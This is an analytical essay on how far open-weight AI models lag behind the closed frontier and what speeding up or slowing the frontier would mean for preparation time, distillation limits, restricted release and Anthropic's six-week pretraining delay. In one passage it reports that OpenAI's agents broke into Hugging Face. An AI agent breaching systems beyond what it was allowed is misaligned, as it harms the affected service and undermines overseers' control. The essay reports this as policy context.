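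The score gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index seems to show a more dramatic change. According to Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026), K3.1 Pro had cut the gap from 12 points to 3, with October scores of 55 for Kimi and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. By early December the gap was back at 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Closed developers appear to have regained their whole lead in about a month.

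Some of that change is real, because OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November. But EconoTimes gives Kimi a score of 46 to 47, eight or nine points lower than in October, and the model is unlikely to have become that much worse in six weeks. Artificial Analysis has changed this index's tests before, and if it did so again, the October and December gaps were measured on different scales. Raschka's estimate of the lag, which uses a more stable index, had grown only by the number of days since Kimi's weights came out. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle", and this swing looks much like earlier ones.

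A clearer answer should come in 2027. Suppose the frontier did double its speed in June 2026, when the lag was six months. By June 2027, the lag would still be six months under a fixed delay, three months under a fixed score gap, and nine months under independent growth. Differences that large should show up in an average over several releases if analysts use the same tests and the same criterion for a match throughout.

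### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

If AI starts to do much of the research, Ho expects it to help leaders more than followers, so the past may be a poor guide. In April 2026 he described the leaders' advantage from this so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". If AI doubled the leaders' speed but made followers only one and a half times as fast, open-weight models would improve at three-quarters of the frontier's speed, and the lag would grow by three months a year. Followers could narrow the difference in speed by paying to use the leaders' models in their own research, but only if the leaders sell access to their best ones.

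In the earlier worked example, growth at that rate cut the public's gain from nine months to six. The public would still gain something, because the new tools would speed up followers.

Computing power could have a similar effect. Ho tentatively thinks the capability gap between American and Chinese companies has stayed roughly the same because the gap in their overall compute has too. American companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but finds the longer term harder to predict because China may learn to make more of its own chips.

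EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch Moonshot's release gap from six months to twelve or more. If "release gap" means the time between Moonshot's major models, and no other developer released a comparable model in the meantime, the average lag would grow by about three months even if each new model were no further behind the frontier on release. These limits would delay the models whether or not the frontier sped up, so they would not necessarily reduce the effect of a speed-up.

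Open-weight developers might also stop publishing their best models. Companies often change their minds about this. In 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that open release was the way forward, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Baidu moved from closed to open after DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba already keeps some models private, apparently including Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.5 on the ECI in May 2026, just above Gemini 3 Pro. If Alibaba had published the weights then, open-weight models would have reached Gemini 3 Pro's level eight weeks before Kimi K3 did.

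Governments could force such a change on many developers at once. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, though they have announced no policy. Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier models would remain available, but new records might have to come from American developers such as Amazon, whose Ergo was almost six months behind. American developers might slow down too, since they can use Chinese models to train their own. Sequoia Capital notes that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling, which came out nearly six months after Kimi K2.5 and had about the same ECI score.

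Decisions about releasing weights may depend on the frontier. EconoTimes describes a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts the company's models into three release tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier. If a developer publishes weights only while a model is well below the frontier, a faster frontier lets it publish sooner, which would push the lag towards a fixed score gap. Fear of dangerous capabilities could have the opposite effect if it leads a developer to withhold any model above a fixed capability level, however far ahead the leaders are.

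Sequoia Capital says every advance at the American frontier gives Chinese developers "another teacher", which is one reason to expect the lag to shrink, or at least not grow. A better closed model produces better training examples, and if AI companies race to sell their models sooner, followers get those examples sooner. The new defences against distillation make the examples harder to get.

### Would a slowdown be a speed-up in reverse?

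If the frontier halves its speed to 8 points a year, open-weight models reach the level 24 points up in month 42 under the fixed-delay rule and month 48 under the fixed-score-gap rule, instead of month 24. Under the independent-growth rule, they still reach it in month 24, but they catch up with the slowed closed models in month 12 and lead from then on.

Real followers may respond differently to a speed-up than to a slowdown. A follower needs more chips and researchers to keep pace when leaders speed up, but when they slow down it keeps those it already has, along with a backlog of known techniques it has not yet adopted. Independent growth could therefore describe a speed-up badly and a slowdown fairly well.

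The closest the frontier has come to a slowdown so far is the plateau after GPT-4, when it gained less than 4 points in 15 months. Open-weight developers caught up with GPT-4 sooner than a fixed delay would predict. On Epoch AI's scores from early 2026, they had taken about two years to match GPT-3.5, though the score for that model is very uncertain. With the same delay, they would have matched GPT-4 in about March 2025, but they matched it eight months earlier, in July 2024.

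Open-weight models did not overtake the closed frontier, however. Llama 3.1 405B came within about a point of the best closed model, and seven weeks later OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Had the GPT-4 plateau lasted, open-weight developers might have slowed down once they had nobody left to copy, as followers do in Gan's model. A frontier slowdown might delay open-weight models very little while they still have existing advances to copy, and more once they have caught up. The plateau ended too soon to test whether the delay grows after that point.

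## What follows for speeding up or slowing the frontier

The lag gives people time to prepare for a capability before everyone can use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this limited period an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still strengthen their defences.

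Toner doubts that governments can permanently keep a dangerous capability from spreading, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once somebody has built it. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller groups, and eventually anyone with a gaming computer.

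Toner would instead use the buffer to make society less vulnerable. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems what to expect, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. AISI describes a narrower version for computer security, in which defenders use the best closed models to protect their systems before attackers can get the same abilities, without safeguards, from open-weight models. AISI estimated in July that defenders have four to seven months to do this.

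### More to prepare for in the same time

Under the fixed-delay rule, speeding up the frontier doesn't change the time available to prepare for each capability, but more capabilities arrive during that time. In the worked example with a six-month lag, the frontier gains 8 points in six months at its old speed and 16 points at double that speed.

Suppose every 4 points bring a new kind of attack, and defenders need three months to prepare for each and can work on only one at a time. At the old speed, closed models gain a new attack every three months, and defenders are always ready three months before open-weight models gain it too. At double speed, closed models gain a new attack every six weeks. Defenders still have six months' notice of each attack, but they are ready in time for only the first three, and only just for the third. They are six weeks late for the fourth and seven and a half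 months late for the eighth.

They may also get less notice. Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its own models were close to that point. Suppose testers can make such a forecast when the frontier is 8 points short of the capability. At 16 points a year, closed models reach it six months after the forecast and open-weight models twelve months after. If the frontier moves twice as fast, closed models take three months and open-weight models nine. By this definition, a faster frontier shortens the buffer even if the lag stays the same.

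Toner warns that her strategy might fail if AI advances very quickly. She is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

### Do better tools make up for it?

A faster frontier also benefits defenders. In the example, a defender with the best closed model would lead an attacker with the best open-weight model by 16 points instead of 8. Scott Alexander, who finds the six-month lead reassuring, argues in Astral Codex Ten that the balance will favour defenders even after dangerous open-weight models arrive. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, is an example of how such a lead can help.

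However, weaknesses still have to be fixed once they are found. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure anyone. AI has so far sped up finding weaknesses much more than fixing them. Software developers have to test every fix, because a bad one can break working systems. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Administrators then have to install the fix without interrupting services. Hospitals, water companies and ports often do this with old equipment and few security staff, and training more can take years.

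Training a better model doesn't make any of this faster. The Next Web contrasts a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week, with a hospital, which can't. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

In biology, the lead may hardly help defenders. In its July statement, Anthropic worries that capable models could quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defending against them would take years at best. A six-month lag is far too short for that, so defenders have to start before closed models have the capability. The time they have then depends on when the public gets it. In the worked example, a vaccine programme that starts in month 0 has 24 months at the old frontier speed but only 15 after the speed doubles.

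A faster frontier also weakens Alexander's case for leaving open-weight models alone for now. He expects governments to act after a first small disaster, since AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He admits progress might be so fast that nobody attempts an attack in between. If the frontier moves twice as fast, closed models get from the first level to the second in half the time. Under the fixed-delay rule, open-weight models do the same six months later, so there is half as much time for a smaller attack to serve as a warning.

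### Two levers

Under the date formula, T_open = T_frontier + τ, delaying the frontier or lengthening the lag postpones public access to a capability. The table shows the effect of a three-month change of each kind on the capability 24 points up, with the frontier moving at its old speed.

| Change | Closed models (month) | Open-weight models (month) | Preparation time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
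| None | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Frontier three months later | 21 | 27 | 6 |
| Lag three months longer | 18 | 27 | 9 |

Lengthening the lag looks better, because it adds preparation time without delaying access to closed models. But it doesn't reduce the dangers from the closed models themselves. Toner says her approach does not cover the risk of losing control of AI, which is a main reason others want to delay the frontier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for more time after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities.

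A longer lag also helps only temporarily if defenders can't keep up. With three more months of lag, the defenders in the earlier example would be ready for five attacks instead of three, but late for the sixth. If the frontier had kept to its old speed, they would have been ready for all of them.

Delaying the frontier makes everybody wait longer for its benefits. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, recalls in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

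There are several ways to lengthen the lag:

- **Limits on distillation.** Anthropic favours these, along with controls on the sale of chips to China. The new safeguards hide much of a model's reasoning, including from honest customers who would like to check it. It is still unclear how far such limits hold followers back.
- **Restricted release.** Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gives approved defenders a special version of GPT-5.4. Ee and Kraprayoon support the practice but admit that it delays useful products, makes developers' claims hard to check and divides organisations into haves and have-nots.
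- **Limits on open release.** Almost nobody openly asks for a ban. Anthropic wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and concedes that this would have to include China to be effective. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more capable models. Toner welcomes a delay of limited length. The main cost is to people's independence, since Alexander fears a future in which everyone depends on a few companies for AI.

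Restricted release did not keep Mythos-level abilities from the public for long. By December 2026, an open-weight model did about as well as the later Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. In June, Uren (2026) had prematurely argued in a security newsletter that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos moot.

Limits on open release are weak if they bind only some developers. For example, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private, but this delayed public access to weights at that level of capability by at most eight weeks, because Moonshot then released Kimi K3.

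Limiting distillation can also make slowing the American frontier less effective at slowing China. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shares the view that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. But if limits on distillation succeed, Chinese developers will depend less on the American frontier, and delaying it will delay them less.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

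In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. In his November essay, he outlines a law to slow the frontier but rejects a complete pause, because he considers one infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

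Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff away from frontier development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

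The AI Futures Project expects it to achieve much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this figure is a slight underestimate.

The estimate is so low because it assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models, then use what they have learned once pretraining begins. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. The estimate covers only the late start of pretraining, so it may miss some of the effect of moving 100 people to other work.

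Rules that slow research itself should have more effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to develop better ones. Anthropic will try 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities.

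| Measure | Estimate by | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Lifland | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months for fully automated AI research |
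| 15% cap from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | About a year for rapid AI-driven progress |

Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's model, and the other estimates come from the group itself, so the estimates are not independent. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. But it makes sense that a repeated wait has more effect than a single late start, because it slows the research behind every later model. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous, only slightly worse model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

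Under the fixed-delay rule, postponing dangerous capabilities at the frontier by two or three days postpones them in open-weight models by the same amount. If open-weight models improve partly on their own, the effect is smaller. A change that small would be undetectable among the differences between individual releases.

### Why one company can speed up the frontier but not slow it

The frontier reaches a capability when the first company does. If companies A, B and so on would reach capability C on different dates, the frontier date is the earliest:

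T_frontier(C) = min(T_A(C), T_B(C), …)

Suppose Anthropic would reach some capability on June 1 and OpenAI on June 15. If Anthropic takes six weeks longer, OpenAI gets there first and the frontier is delayed by only two weeks. If Anthropic gets there six weeks sooner, the frontier advances by the full six weeks. A leading company can therefore bring a capability forward by any amount on its own, but can postpone it only until the next company reaches it. Under the fixed-delay rule, the same is true of the date the public gets it.

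A leader on the ECI typically keeps its place for only about seven weeks, so the next company is usually close behind. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that this competition pressures each company not to slow down alone.

A company well behind the leader can speed up without moving the frontier, unless it overtakes the leader or prompts the leader to speed up too. Amodei argues for staying ahead on the grounds that the leading company can best persuade others to adopt its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that leading also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right, a leader that speeds up may bring later frontier advances forward by more than its own gain, because its rivals try harder.

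### Could compulsory open release slow the frontier?

Open-weight models can also influence the frontier. In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) asks for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Models that a company keeps to itself would be exempt. Gold says this would slow the frontier more effectively than the rules Amodei wants, because the leading companies would help write those rules and could most easily afford to follow them.

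The law would work by making it less profitable to lead. A company pays for an expensive training run partly because it can then charge for a model nobody else has. If any firm could host the same model from the day of its release, competition would push the price towards the cost of running it. Investors currently expect a large reward for leading. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November stock market debut, the largest ever (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If companies expected less revenue, they would probably spend less on the next model.

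But the law would also cut the lag behind released models to zero. In the worked example, the capability 24 points up would then still reach the public at month 24 only if the frontier slowed by a quarter, from 16 to 12 points a year. To keep its public date, a capability only 8 points up would require the frontier to slow by half, and one 48 points up would require it to slow by a seventh. The law would therefore bring the next few capabilities to the public sooner unless it slowed the frontier drastically, but a moderate slowdown would postpone distant ones.

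Defenders would lose their head start unless companies gave them access before release. The exemption for private models could also defeat the law's purpose, because a company could stop selling its strongest models and use them to develop better ones. The true frontier would then keep advancing even if released models stopped improving. If only the United States passed such a law, foreign companies could keep their weights private and win the customers that American companies lost.

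Gold's reasoning also applies to measures that lengthen the lag. Cheap open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge. If governments hold those models back, leading becomes more profitable, and companies may spend some of the extra profit on reaching the next level sooner. Adding three months to the lag might then delay public access by less than three months.

### If the leaders stop and others don't

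The usual objection to a pause by the leading companies is that less careful developers would take over. In a made-up example from a reader of StanislavKrym's post, a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, so it would be unwise to stop alone. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and could prove they had paused, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

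The lag gives a rough idea of how long the leaders could stop before others caught up. If open-weight developers kept up their usual speed, they would catch up in about six months, the length of the lag. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. This implies that Chinese developers would move at one to two thirds of their usual speed during a halt. On either estimate, an American halt lasting the "year or two" that Amodei would like to gain would probably use up the whole lead, while a slowdown would use it up more gradually.

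Chinese companies would probably take over from the halted leaders, since nearly all the record-setting open-weight models since early 2025 have come from them. If they passed the halted leaders and kept publishing their weights, anyone could download the best model in the world. Society would then have no time to prepare for its new capabilities, apart from any time the developer spent testing it. But these companies might stop publishing their weights once they were ahead.

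Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about losing the lead, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which might let the American lab do research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, it could regain three months of lost lead in a little over three months.

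The lag has stayed roughly constant since 2024, which gives some reason to doubt that American laboratories have been moving almost twice as fast as Chinese ones. At that rate, open-weight models would have fallen far behind. Distillation and copying may have made up the difference, in which case the American advantage in computing power would count for more once companies had secured their models. Parrack himself calls the lead "functionally illusory" if other countries can take it overnight by distilling models or stealing their weights. Anthropic's delay may therefore matter more for the security work done during those six weeks than for slowing the frontier by two or three days.
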